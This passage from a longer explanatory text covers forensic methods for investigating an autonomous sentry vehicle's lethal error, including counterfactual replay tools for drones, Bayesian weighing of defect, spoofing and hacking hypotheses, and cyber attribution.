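Investigators need to correct for differences between clocks when they rebuild the timeline. Suppose the vehicle logged the first shot at 21:16:38 and the control station logged the stop button at 21:16:42, which would suggest that the soldier took four seconds to react. But both machines also recorded the loss of the radio link, the vehicle at 21:16:07 and the station at 21:16:10, so the station's clock was three seconds ahead. The soldier therefore pressed the button one second after the first shot, which makes operator error a much weaker explanation.

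If the software really does reload an old map whenever the link returns, the replays might come out like this:

| Change in the replay | Does the launcher fire? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| Software from before the update | No |
| Radio link stays up | No |
| Current map of friendly positions | No |
| Thermal image corrected by two degrees | Yes |
| Surveyed position instead of satellite position | Yes |

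Three changes prevent the shots in replay. Each interrupts the same chain of events, in which the link drops, the updated software loads an old map, and the patrol no longer counts as friendly. Correcting the imager or position errors makes no difference, so those errors probably weren't necessary for the shooting. Replay cannot show what the soldier would have done if somebody had passed on the new route, so investigators need interviews or a trial with other operators to study that.

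Changing one factor at a time can miss causes that duplicate each other. If the old map and a misaligned imager would each have been enough to cause the shots, the robot still fires in the replay when only one is corrected, so neither seems to matter. Investigators then have to test combinations. Five factors that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

Investigators may have to repeat the same replay many times to catch a failure that depends on timing, like the pause flaw in PX4. If an error appears in one replay out of 50 on average, they need about 150 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

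### From a disturbed controller to the code behind it

An ordinary flight log shows where a drone was and where it was supposed to be, but not which instructions its program executed. Investigators can therefore see that the drone became unstable without knowing where in the code to look. *From Control Model to Program* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2020) presented MAYDAY, a tool that connects the flight log to the executed instructions for the ArduPilot autopilot.

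MAYDAY uses a map of how the variables in ArduPilot's control loops (the controllers for position, velocity and acceleration) depend on one another. It links each connection on the map to the code that implements it. Before the flight, it adds instructions to the program that record which parts of this code run.

After a crash, MAYDAY works backwards through the log to find the controller that went wrong first. How it went wrong suggests where the error entered:

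- If the drone stopped following the controller's target, and its recorded speed doesn't fit its recorded acceleration, the program probably mishandled sensor data.
- If the drone stopped following the target but speed and acceleration do fit together, the likely cause is a bad setting or a miscalculation in the controller.
- If the target itself departed from the mission, the error probably came in with a mission command.

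MAYDAY then follows the record of executed code backwards along that route and lists the blocks of code involved. A block is a short run of instructions that the program always executes together.

In one test, a drone flying at 2 metres per second received an order to slow to 15 centimetres per second so that it could film a landscape. Afterwards it ignored every order to speed up. MAYDAY found that the velocity controller's target no longer matched the ordered speed, and it listed 12 blocks of code. One contained a check meant to reject speeds below 20 centimetres per second, but the check mistakenly tested the drone's current speed setting instead of the requested one. It accepted the order to slow down because the current setting was still 2 metres per second. After that, the current setting was below the limit, so the check rejected every new order.

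Kim and colleagues tested MAYDAY on ten accidents based on real ArduPilot bugs. They staged the accidents in a simulator because real crashes would have been dangerous. In every case, MAYDAY listed between 7 and 50 blocks of code, or 22 to 137 lines, that included the bug. A simpler search, without the map's guidance or the record of executed code, returned between 4,084 and 5,425 blocks. Two general-purpose bug finders, Cppcheck and Coverity, found none of the ten bugs.

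A person still has to read the listed lines and find the mistake. Language models can now do much of this reading, but narrowing the search probably still helps them, as it did in the preliminary trial by Liang and colleagues.

MAYDAY does not show whether anyone acted with hostile intent. Kim and colleagues point out that all ten accidents could also have been attacks. In four of them, ArduPilot accepted a dangerous control setting because a check was missing. MAYDAY would trace the accident to the missing check whether an operator chose the setting to help the drone carry a heavier load or an attacker sent it. The developers had only partly corrected these four bugs and explained that adding every such check might make the program too large for some flight computers.

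MAYDAY also works badly when the disturbance comes from outside. Kim and colleagues call it "fundamentally not suitable" for spoofed sensors, because the cause of the accident is then not in the program. In an example Choi and colleagues examined for RVPLAYER, a gust hit a drone during a sharp turn, and within a tenth of a second MAYDAY classed every controller as abnormal. It identified the position controller as the source, although the harmful setting belonged to the velocity controller. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, MAYDAY failed to handle six of the 12 cases of tampered settings.

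MAYDAY nevertheless remains a standard reference. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of how computer-controlled machines withstand faults and attacks, presents it as a structured way to analyse drone crashes.

### Replaying the wind

Investigators can replay a crash by feeding the recorded sensor readings back into the software, but only if they change nothing else. A drone with a different setting would have turned differently, so its sensors would have measured something other than what was recorded on the flight that crashed.

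RVPLAYER avoids this by separating the drone's own motion from the effect of its surroundings. It uses equations fitted to the drone's normal flights to predict how the drone should accelerate, given what its motors are doing. Whatever remains must have come from outside:

outside push = measured acceleration − acceleration expected from the motors

If the motors should accelerate the drone eastwards at 3 metres per second squared but it accelerates at only 2.2, something is pushing it west and reducing its acceleration by 0.8. RVPLAYER records that push, whatever its cause. In the simulator, it applies the same push at the same moment to a virtual drone, which can respond differently from the real one. This is an approximation, because wind pushes differently on a drone that is tilted differently.

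The main example from Choi and colleagues is the delivery drone whose crash came days after an attacker had changed one control setting. The attacker raised the setting from 0.6 to 5.7. It is a gain, which determines how hard the drone corrects an error in its horizontal speed:

requested acceleration = gain × speed error

A drone accelerates sideways by tilting, and the tilt it needs is the angle whose tangent is the requested acceleration divided by gravity (9.8 metres per second squared). On a straight flight the speed error might be 0.05 metres per second. The original gain then calls for a tilt of 0.2 degrees and the altered one for 1.7 degrees, which hardly matters. If a sharp turn in a strong gust produces an error of 2 metres per second, the original gain requests 1.2 metres per second squared, or a tilt of 7 degrees. The altered gain requests 11.4, or 49 degrees. The drone lurches,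 overshoots the speed it was aiming for and lurches back. (The speed errors here are illustrative, while the two gains are from the paper.)

Operators had made several legitimate changes to other settings in the meantime, so the log offered a number of suspects. Choi and colleagues replayed the last flight with different changes:

| Change in the replay | Does the drone crash? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
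| Undo the change from 0.6 to 5.7 | No |
| Undo an unrelated setting change | Yes |
| Remove the wind | No |

The crash required both the altered gain and the wind. The attacker's change to the gain created the underlying weakness, and a gust during the turn triggered the crash. An investigator who looked only at the last flight would probably have blamed the weather.

With more suspects, RVPLAYER searches for the smallest set of changes that prevents the crash. It starts with random combinations, keeps the ones that work best, and mixes and alters them to produce the next generation. A combination counts only if the flight before the accident stays the same and the mission ends normally, which rules out trivial solutions such as leaving the drone switched off. In the tests with tampered settings, the log contained ten setting changes, and the search needed between 112 and 178 replays. These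 took between about half an hour and two hours and 20 minutes in the simulator, but that many real flights would have been impractical.

The team also checked whether such replays predict what a real drone would do. They flew a drone around a square course while changing three settings. On the same day, they repeated the flight with some or all of the changes left out, flying each combination five times. The simulated flights stayed close to the real ones. This is good evidence for the method, although the drone flew only in a light breeze.

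### Finding a deceived sensor

RVPLAYER treats false sensor signals differently because they corrupt the log. It relies on investigators knowing where and how the vehicle really ended up, for example by measuring the crash site. If the replay ends in the same state, RVPLAYER rules out spoofing and searches the settings and safety checks. Otherwise, it assumes that at least one sensor gave false readings.

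RVPLAYER then tests the sensors one after another. If the last satellite position matches the crash site, it accepts the satellite receiver and uses the receiver's altitude reading to check the barometer. Next, it replays the flight using only the motion sensors and compares the result with the satellite track. It continues until a sensor's readings conflict with those of the sensors that have passed.

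RVPLAYER can also estimate when gradual spoofing began. The gap between the satellite track and the track from the motion sensors always grows a little as the motion sensors drift. Suppose a spoofer starts to shift the satellite position by one metre per second. The gap's growth rate rises from nearly zero to one metre per second within a single measurement interval, although the gap shows no visible jump. With ten measurements a second, the growth rate changes at 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 metres per second squared at that moment, and hardly changes before or after. In most of the tests on drones and ground rovers, this spike gave the starting time to within about a second.

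Choi and colleagues report that RVPLAYER found the cause of every accident they studied, in a set of 1,194 attack instances. Only 48 instances involved drones or rovers. The other 1,146, or 96 percent, applied one kind of satellite spoofing, starting at different moments, to recordings of five car journeys, and 1,001 of these pushed the car far enough off course to count as an accident. The 48 drone and rover instances are more informative because they include tampered settings, flawed safety checks and several kinds of deceived sensor.

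A comparison with other tools also included ten accidents with natural causes, and RVPLAYER did not attribute any of them to an attack. This is a better test than FIRA's, in which a poisoned model caused every crash. But with only ten accidents, a tool that wrongly reported an attack after one natural accident in five would still classify all ten correctly about one time in nine.

The results also depend on the log. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker can send commands and deceive sensors but cannot get into the control program or edit the log, and that investigators have both the vehicle and its records. They say RVPLAYER will be ineffective if someone has hijacked the control software. If several sensors are deceived at once, there may be no trustworthy reading to check the others against, and RVPLAYER then reports every unverified sensor as spoofed. RVPLAYER could therefore help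 investigate a forged command or false signals, but not an intruder who controls the sentry vehicle's computer.

### Following a measurement through the system

Investigators can also locate an error without replay, by following a single measurement from the sensor through the network into the program and looking for where it changed. Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) partly automated this method in *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*. They designed it for electricity systems with many small sources, such as solar panels and household batteries, not for weapons.

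The method starts from the measurement that looked abnormal. It traces the program's data flow backwards to where that measurement entered, and forwards to the command the program sent to the equipment. It then compares the value measured in the field with the values in the network message and the program's log. It also checks whether the value is unusual compared with records of normal operation, and whether later values in the program changed as expected.

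Ahsan and colleagues tried this on five made-up incidents:

| Case | True cause | What the records showed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equipment fault | The same abnormal value in all three records | Fault |
| 2 | False data inserted on the network | The network and program values matched each other but not the field value | False data |
| 3 | Attack on the program's memory | Normal readings, but an unexpected value later in the program | Memory attack |
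| 4 | Attack on the program's memory | Slightly unusual readings that matched, then an unexpected value later in the program | Memory attack |
| 5 | Equipment fault, with an altered network message | The same mismatch as in case 2 | False data (wrong) |

In the fifth case, the equipment was faulty and produced an abnormal reading of 1,972,301.79. An attacker slightly altered this to 1,896,739.424 in the network message. Because the records no longer matched, the method detected the pattern for false data and missed the pattern for a fault, even though the attack had not caused the failure. Someone with a motive to hide a weapon's defect, such as a manufacturer facing blame, could try the same trick.

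Ahsan and colleagues acknowledge that five invented cases can illustrate how a method works but can't establish how often it is right, and they plan a larger benchmark. An analyst still has to choose the relevant path through the program and draw the conclusion. Noisy measurements can produce the wrong pattern, and the correct pattern may not appear if logs are missing.

Investigators of the sentry vehicle could still use the same comparison. They could check whether the direction the thermal imager reported matched the one in the vehicle's internal message and the one the targeting software used. A mismatch between the first two would point to the internal network, and a mismatch between the last two would point to the program. But investigators would need to draw these conclusions more cautiously than in the table. An attacker who deceives the sensor also puts the same false value into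 all three records, so the attack would look like the equipment fault in case 1. An unexpected value inside the program may also come from either a rare software defect or an attack on the program's memory.

### What a successful replay leaves open

Replay has a similar limitation. Suppose the sentry vehicle's log contains a position 60 metres from the true one, and the launcher fires when investigators feed this position into the software. They have shown that the false position was enough to cause the shots, but not where it came from. A spoofer, a broken receiver or a mistake in the navigation code could have put the same position in the log, and the rest of the software would have reacted the same way.

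If the vehicle stored its raw distance measurements to the satellites, investigators can run both the navigation code and an independent program on them. If the independent program calculates the correct position, the fault is in the vehicle's navigation code or its settings. If it also gets a position 60 metres off, the measurements were already wrong, and the code is probably not the cause. Investigators then need evidence from outside the vehicle, such as the records of other receivers nearby, to determine whether the cause was a spoofer or a faulty receiver.

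Slow deception is the hardest to recognise. A false signal can drift too gradually for the robot's detectors, a problem that *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) also describes. A replay of the log may then look normal until shortly before the error.

Learned models cause the same difficulty. If investigators run the recorded thermal images through the same model, it will normally classify the patrol as hostile again, whether the training images were inadequate, an enemy had placed a misleading panel at the edge of the forest, or someone had planted a backdoor. The replay confirms that the label came from the model and the images, but investigators still have to examine the scene and the training data to find the cause.

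A failed replay is also ambiguous. RVPLAYER treats it as a sign of false sensor signals, but gaps in the log or an inaccurate simulator could also make the replay end in the wrong place. Choi and colleagues count it as spoofing when an attacker jams a drone's camera and the drone hits an obstacle, because the obstacle was there and the drone did not detect it. By that rule, a drone whose learned model failed to detect the obstacle would also count as spoofed.

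### Newer methods and the missing test

MAYDAY and RVPLAYER deal mainly with controlling movement, but the sentry vehicle's error may have arisen in recognising people or deciding to fire. Research on self-driving cars is closer to this problem. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) replayed accidents in a simulator, changing first the surroundings and then the car's settings. In one example, a car stopped abruptly in a roundabout behind a red truck. When the truck was removed, the car drove on. The car's learned model had put the probability that it should brake at about 20 percent, probably because the truck resembled a red light, and the software braked at anything above 10 percent. Raising that threshold to 50 percent also prevented the stop.

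Either change prevents the accident in replay, but that doesn't show the threshold was a mistake, because a higher one might make the car miss a real red light. Feng and colleagues also reran 200 slightly altered journeys, and the car completed more missions with the new settings than with the old ones. Changes to a weapon would need the same kind of check, because one that saves the patrol in a replay could also stop the vehicle from firing at a real attacker.

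Their tests covered 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. The method found a responsible setting for ten types but not for the other two, which account for seven accidents. In those seven, the cars lacked a needed function, such as avoiding a vehicle that approaches from the side, so no setting could help. The method also needs software with separate parts for tasks such as perception and planning. If a single learned model turns camera images directly into steering commands, the method can still identify the object that triggered the accident, but not the part or setting responsible.

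*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a way to investigate failures in autonomous heavy vehicles from the recording of the incident alone, without rebuilding the scene in a simulator. This could be useful when an army has a log but no accurate simulator for the vehicle, though investigators could not test an explanation by changing the simulated scene. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) is about predicting what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had braked or accelerated instead. Such a video might help investigators judge whether a different action would have avoided an accident, but it would only be a model's prediction.

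Automatic tools still leave much of the checking to people. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), a program that searched for failures in a drone system returned 11 candidates. One of the researchers and the system's lead software architect then compared the logs of two programs for each candidate to decide which failures were real.

None of these studies tested its method blind on a real military robot. In such a test, one team would stage incidents caused by software defects, broken parts, operator mistakes, false signals and intrusions, including some with two causes. It would damage some logs and let an intruder edit others. A second team would investigate without knowing what the first had done, and the organisers would count how often it named the wrong cause. An army could do this with unloaded weapons on a test range. It may have good reasons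 to keep the results secret, but unless it publishes them, outsiders can only guess how often an official finding of "software fault" or "hacking" is wrong.

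## Weighing the explanations with probabilities

If the sentry vehicle's launcher fires again in a replay, the cause may be a software defect or a false navigation signal. Most findings, like this one, make some causes more likely and others less likely without establishing which one is correct. Investigators can use Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, to combine these findings.

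### Bayes' rule

For each possible cause, investigators need two numbers. The starting probability is how likely they thought the cause was before they saw the finding. The likelihood is how probable the finding would be if that cause were the true one. They multiply the two, then divide by the sum of these products for all the causes, so that the results add up to 100 percent. For a cause C and a finding F,

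P(C | F) = P(F | C) × P(C) ÷ P(F)

P(C) is the starting probability, P(F | C) is the likelihood, and P(F) is the sum of the products. P(C | F) is the probability of the cause after investigators have seen the finding.

People often confuse P(F | C) with P(C | F). A defect may make the launcher fire again in 80 percent of replays, but the chance that a launcher that fires again has a defect can be higher or lower than 80 percent, because it also depends on how common defects are and how often other causes produce the same result.

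The updated probability becomes the starting probability for the next finding. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) uses the rule this way to estimate which of a machine's sensors is under attack, and updates the estimate each time the machine's alarm system reports.

### Three findings about the sentry vehicle

Suppose the investigators don't yet know about the old map. They have found that the vehicle's software matches the approved version, that a replay reproduces the shots, and that the satellite position was inconsistent with the motion sensor readings shortly before the first shot. The percentages in this example are invented to show the method.

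| Cause | Starting probability | Likelihood: software matches | Likelihood: replay reproduces shots | Likelihood: sensors disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software defect | 50% | 99% | 80% | 2% |
| Hardware fault | 20% | 99% | 5% | 5% |
| Operator error | 15% | 99% | 30% | 2% |
| Deceived sensors | 10% | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| Compromise | 5% | 30% | 10% | 5% |

The software nearly always matches unless somebody changed it. Even after a compromise it matches in 30 percent of cases, because the intruder may have sent a forged order or restored the official version afterwards. For compromise, the first product is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015. The products for all five causes add up to 0.9555, so the probability of compromise falls to 0.015 ÷ 0.9555, or about 1.6 percent. The same calculation for the other causes and findings gives:

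| Cause | Start | After software check | After replay | After sensor comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software defect | 50% | 51.8% | 74.6% | 12.2% |
| Hardware fault | 20% | 20.7% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Operator error | 15% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Deceived sensors | 10% | 10.4% | 14.9% | 85.5% |
| Compromise | 5% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

After two findings, the probability of a defect is about 75 percent, but closing the case at that point would be premature. The replay is equally likely to succeed with a defect or with deceived sensors, so it does not help distinguish them. The defect still leads only because it started out five times as likely as deceived sensors. The third finding is 35 times as probable with deceived sensors as with a defect (70 ÷ 2), so deceived sensors end up seven times as likely as the defect.

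If the sensors had agreed instead, the probability of the defect would have risen only from 75 to 83 percent. Investigators would expect agreement from most of the causes, so they would learn less from it.

### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The 2 percent in the last column of the first table deserves suspicion. Other units had complained all week about their satellite navigation. If someone was sending false signals in the area, the sensors may well have disagreed that night even though a defect caused the deaths. The complaints also make deceived sensors a more plausible cause to begin with. The investigators should therefore repeat the calculation with different inputs:

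| Changed input | Deceived sensors | Software defect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 12% |
| Deceived sensors start at 2%, defect at 58% | 51% | 42% |
| Both start at 30% | 96% | 3% |
| Sensors disagree 10% of the time with every other cause | 55% | 39% |
| Sensors disagree 20% of the time with every other cause | 38% | 54% |
| Both start at 30%, and sensors disagree 20% of the time with every other cause | 74% | 21% |
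| Sensors disagree only 20% of the time when deceived, because the spoofer works slowly | 63% | 31% |

Deceived sensors are the most probable explanation in all but one of these cases, but often by a margin too small to rely on. The investigators would learn more by checking how often the sensors disagree on ordinary nights, which the vehicle's old logs may show, than by arguing about the starting probabilities.

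The 5 percent chance that the replay would reproduce shots caused by a hardware fault is also questionable. It fits a fault that doesn't affect the recorded inputs, such as a faulty motor in the launcher. But a misaligned thermal imager would have affected the recorded pictures, so the replay would probably reproduce the shots. If the figure were 50 percent, the final probability of a hardware fault would be about 7 percent instead of 0.8 percent.

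Multiplying the likelihoods also assumes that the findings are independent given each cause, so if investigators knew the cause, learning of one finding wouldn't change how likely another is. Suppose the vehicle's navigation software also raised an alarm because the sensors disagreed. If the investigators count the alarm as a fourth finding with the same likelihoods as the third, the probability of deceived sensors rises from 86 to 99.5 percent, even though the alarm and the disagreement are the same event.

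*Active Bayesian Inference* assumes that attacks on different sensors are independent, and defends this by saying that a powerful attacker could target any sensor. That seems to justify suspecting every sensor, but not treating the attacks as independent. If two sensors each have a 10 percent chance of being under attack, independence gives a 1 percent chance that both are. If an attacker who deceives one usually deceives the other too, the chance could be close to 10 percent.

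The sentry-vehicle calculation also assumes that exactly one of the five causes is responsible. If an enemy jams the radio link and this triggers a defect, the case does not fit in any single row. Investigators can add rows for such combinations and one for causes nobody has thought of, although they will struggle to give that last row a likelihood. They should not leave out a possible cause because it seems far-fetched, since that sets its starting probability to zero and no amount of evidence can then raise it.

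### A Bayesian network for floodgates

*Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures* (Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool of this kind for Dutch floodgates. A gate may open or close at the wrong time if its water-level sensor sends incorrect measurements. The operator then has to decide whether to repair the sensor or look for an intruder, because a new sensor won't help if an attacker can corrupt that one too.

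A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show which factors influence which others, together with the probabilities for each influence. The floodgate network has three layers:

- The top layer contains eight conditions that may have contributed to the problem. Five of them point towards an attack: easy physical access, easy network access, no check on the integrity of the sensor's data, software in the sensor, and a lack of updates. The other three, which point towards a failure, are poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and an exposed location.
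- The middle layer is the cause, which is either an attack or a technical failure.
- The bottom layer contains nine test results, such as suspicious network traffic, a deteriorated cable, or a sensor that works again after cleaning.

Eight conditions that can each be present or absent give 256 combinations, too many to ask experts about. The team asked for only nine numbers, one for each condition and one for causes of attack that are not on the list, and calculated the rest. In the part of the results they published, an attack has a probability of 97 percent when all five attack conditions are present and none of the failure conditions is. Each failure condition then multiplies this by a fixed fraction. The published values imply fractions of about 0.25 for poor maintenance, 0.39 for missing shielding and 0.25 for an exposed location. With all three,

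0.97 × 0.25 × 0.39 × 0.25 ≈ 0.02.

The numbers came from experts because the Dutch water sector had recorded few or no cyberattacks and would not share its reports of technical failures. Ten people with experience of safety or security in the sector gave estimates, five in a workshop and five by questionnaire, and the team averaged them. A different group had helped choose the conditions and tests.

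Chockalingam and colleagues tried the network on two invented scenarios. In the first, the sensor was hard to reach but badly maintained, and it worked again after cleaning. The network gave a higher probability to a technical failure than to an attack. In the second, strangers could easily reach a well-maintained sensor, and another sensor also gave wrong measurements. The network gave a higher probability to an attack. Both results are sensible, but they mostly show that the network reproduces its experts' opinions. The team had no real floodgate or suitable test system to check how often the network is right, and they acknowledge that an operator therefore can't know how much to trust it.

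For the sentry vehicle, designers would have to add operator error and deceived sensors to the possible causes, and allow for two causes at once. They would need new numbers, since Chockalingam and colleagues consider theirs valid only for a specific type of floodgate in a specific setting. They would also have to interpret some test results differently. If two satellite receivers on the vehicle show the same wrong position, a spoofer may have deceived both, or both may run the same defective program.

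Copying the three failure conditions would be particularly risky. In the floodgate network, they reduce the probability of an attack from 97 to 2 percent before anyone runs a test. An enemy who knew this could choose a badly maintained vehicle in an exposed place, where investigators would expect a breakdown. A weapon's network would also need a blind test on staged incidents.

### No base rate for hacked weapons

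The starting probability for compromise should ideally come from a base rate, the share of past lethal errors by similar weapons that hackers caused. No one has published this figure.

The teams that protect the Pentagon's networks reported 12,077 cyber incidents from 2015 to 2021, according to GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022). About 98 percent of those with usable data involved malicious software, and only 165 fell into the two categories for unauthorised access to a system. The counts do not show how many incidents affected weapons, and the details are classified. GAO also found that 91 percent of the reports did not give the date of discovery and 68 percent did not state how the attack had reached the network. The annual number of incidents fell from 3,880 to 948 over the period. Officials attributed the fall to better defences, but worse detection could also have lowered the count.

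DOT&E wrote in its fiscal year 2022 report that years of assessments had borne out the assumption that adversaries have already breached the Pentagon's networks. This might justify a starting probability above 5 percent. But an intruder in an army's networks would still need to do much more to control a launcher, and may be there only to spy.

Past cases are also of little help in estimating how likely hacking is. The inquiries into the Patriot failures and the gun at Lohatla did not blame hackers, but there are too few such cases to establish that hacking is rare. Even if 20 thorough inquiries had found no hacking, it could still cause as much as 14 percent of cases, because at that rate 20 cases in a row would be free of hacking about one time in 20. Many of the known cases also involve older weapons that were less connected than today's robots.

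The lack of cases also makes it hard to train software to classify incidents. Ahsan and colleagues note that system failures are rare even in electricity networks, and that the examples are usually split unevenly between faults and attacks. If only one example in 100 is an attack, a program that labels every incident a fault is 99 percent accurate.

Investigators can partly avoid the problem by publishing their likelihoods separately from their starting probabilities. They might report that the sensor disagreement is 35 times as probable with spoofing as with a defect. A reader who thinks spoofing was rare in the area can then apply a lower starting probability for it without rejecting the investigators' technical work.

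### Attackers who imitate faults

An attacker may try to make an attack look like a fault, so the probability of seeing the evidence if the robot was compromised depends on how careful the intruder was.

In the sentry-vehicle example, the first two findings reduced the probability of compromise from 5 to 0.3 percent. Suppose instead that a careful intruder has a 95 percent chance of leaving the approved software in place and an 80 percent chance of choosing a method that replay reproduces, such as a forged order that looks valid. The same two findings then raise the probability of compromise to about 7 percent, because a careful intruder would try to produce them. If investigators suspect a capable state, they should give careful and careless intruders separate rows.

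Since somebody may also plant signs of an intrusion that never happened, evidence should count for more if it would be hard to fake.

### What a missing trace is worth

After a lethal error, officials may say that they found no trace of an intrusion. How much this reduces the probability of a hack depends on how likely they were to find a trace if a hack had occurred.

The search for Air France Flight 447 is a good example. The airliner crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ships listened for 31 days for the underwater beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they later used Bayes' rule to map where the wreck might be.

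Stone and colleagues estimated that the ships' equipment would detect a working beacon within range 90 percent of the time. They went no higher because figures from manufacturers and operators tend to be too high. Each of the two beacons had an 80 percent chance of surviving the crash. The chance of hearing at least one was 92 percent if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only 72 percent if they always survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues gave the 72 percent figure three times as much weight as the other, which produced an estimate of 77 percent. Because the ships heard nothing, the weight of each place they had covered fell to 23 percent of its earlier value, before the map was rescaled.

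Because they doubted that the beacons had worked, they also made a second map that assumed both had failed. In April 2011, after a week, searchers found the wreck in an area that was highly probable on the second map and that the ships had already covered. One recovered beacon gave no signal even when investigators connected it to a fully charged battery. Welsh (2014) observes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had ruled out the area because of the earlier search. Stone (2014) adds in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* that a single calculation covering both the wreck's location and the possible beacon failure would have been better than two maps.

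The same approach works for the sentry vehicle. Suppose compromise starts at 5 percent. If there was an intrusion, there is a 60 percent chance that the vehicle logged it, and a 90 percent chance that investigators would then find the entry. They would find a trace of 54 percent of intrusions and miss 46 percent. If they find none, and would never mistake anything else for a trace,

probability of compromise = (0.05 × 0.46) ÷ (0.05 × 0.46 + 0.95) ≈ 2.4 percent.

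The missing trace only halves the probability of an intrusion. If investigators had wrongly assumed that they would find 99 percent of intrusions, they would have calculated a probability of 0.05 percent. If there was an intrusion after all, there is an 87 percent chance that the vehicle never logged it (0.40 ÷ 0.46), so investigators should look for other records instead of searching the same log again.

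These percentages are also invented, but real intrusions often go unnoticed for a long time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that half the espionage cases in its company investigations went undetected for at least 122 days. Intruders who used one hidden access program stayed for an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days, so the record of how these intruders got in had usually disappeared. Some intruders also cleared the logs. These figures exclude undiscovered intrusions, which may have lasted even longer.

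Weapons may be no easier to monitor than company networks. In one of the Pentagon tests that GAO reviewed in 2018, nobody noticed the testers even though they were deliberately "noisy". In another, operators mistook a simulated attack for an ordinary crash. Finding no trace of an intrusion is much better evidence against hacking if the army has recently tested its detection and knows what share of staged intrusions it catches.

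### How certain is certain enough

Whether 86 percent is enough depends on the decision. Acting on a mistaken explanation causes one kind of harm, and failing to act on a correct one causes another. Action is worthwhile on average if the probability of the explanation exceeds

harm of acting wrongly ÷ (harm of acting wrongly + harm of wrongly failing to act).

Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but rough ratios show how far apart the thresholds are:

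| Decision | Harm of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly failing to act | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ground the fleet | One ninth | 10% |
| Convict a person | 10 times | 91% |
| Retaliate against a state | 50 times | 98% |

An army that accepts the first ratio should ground its sentry vehicles because of the defect, even though the defect has only a 12 percent probability. The more likely explanation, deceived sensors, is also a reason to ground them, because the same false signals could deceive other vehicles. Grounding is easy to reverse if the investigators are wrong. But it has drawbacks, and the ratio would be different at a base that depends on the vehicles to stop nightly attacks. The army could then keep them in service but require a human to approve every shot.

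The ratio for a conviction comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Courts generally avoid putting a number on reasonable doubt. The probability must also be about what the accused did and intended. Even if operator error were 95 percent likely, it might have been an honest mistake that no court should punish.

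Retaliation requires the most certainty, because the army can't undo it and the other state may strike back. It also depends on who was responsible, as well as on what caused the deaths. If deceived sensors are 86 percent likely, and a particular state is 70 percent likely to be responsible if there was deception, the probability that this state caused the deaths is 0.86 × 0.70, or about 60 percent. Suppose a second vehicle's receiver recorded the same false shift, which would happen 80 percent of the time with deceived sensors and 2 percent of the time otherwise. The probability of deceived sensors would rise to 99.6 percent, but the probability that the state was responsible would rise only to about 70 percent. More evidence of deception could not raise it above 70 percent unless it also helped to identify who sent the signals.

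## Naming the attacker and assigning responsibility

Suppose investigators establish that an intruder redrew the sentry vehicle's firing zone an hour before the patrol returned. They still don't know who the intruder was or whether a government gave the order. Most of the evidence on both questions is outside the vehicle.

### From technical traces to a government

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. On the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in; on the operational level, how the whole attack fitted together and what kind of attacker could have carried it out; and on the strategic level, who is responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. A specialist might be almost sure that the false firing zone came from an infected maintenance laptop, fairly confident that the intruder had studied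 the vehicle for months, and quite unsure whether a minister had approved the attack.

Rid and Buchanan describe several kinds of technical clue:

- Attackers need servers and other infrastructure, and often reuse them to save money. If the server that controlled the laptop also appears in an older attack, the same group may be behind both. A rented server may also have left registration records with the company that owns it.
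- Attackers reuse code too. A widely available program says little about its user, but rare code can be a strong link. Researchers were reasonably certain that the authors of Stuxnet also wrote the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important parts that few people could have obtained.
- Working hours can suggest a location. American prosecutors charged five Chinese officers in 2014 partly because their control servers kept Shanghai office hours, with breaks for lunch, nights and weekends.
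- Language settings and slang in the code may suggest where its authors come from. The spying program Careto used servers in many countries, but its developers had worked on computers with Spanish settings.

Sometimes an individual's carelessness links an intrusion to a government. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration records to trace the nickname "cpyy", which appeared in several intrusions, to a real person. That person's online photo album had a folder called "office", and the researcher used details in the pictures to identify a building in Shanghai that housed a Chinese military unit. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing because several sources agree, although they note that some leading security companies are more sceptical of such research.

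Intelligence services can add evidence from outside the computers involved. In 1998, American officials discovered that foreign spies had broken into the Pentagon, NASA and other institutions, in a case they called Moonlight Maze. Investigators combined the computer traces with intercepted communications and human sources. They also checked old overhead images of suspicious buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

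Outsiders usually can't check a conclusion about who hacked a military robot. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Understanding transnational attribution*, states often base their accusations on intelligence they won't share, and their decision to accuse somebody can be strategic or even deceitful.

Motive is easier to discuss in public, but it proves less. After Iran captured the crews of two US Navy boats in January 2016, anonymous officials blamed the crews' "misnavigation" and denied that Iran had used false GPS signals. The U.S. Naval Institute commentary *Misnavigation or Spoofing* (2016) questioned this account and examined whether Iran had the means, motive and opportunity to spoof the boats' GPS. Such a test can clear a suspect that lacked one of the three, but it cannot prove an attack, because a state can have all three when a tired crew misreads a chart.

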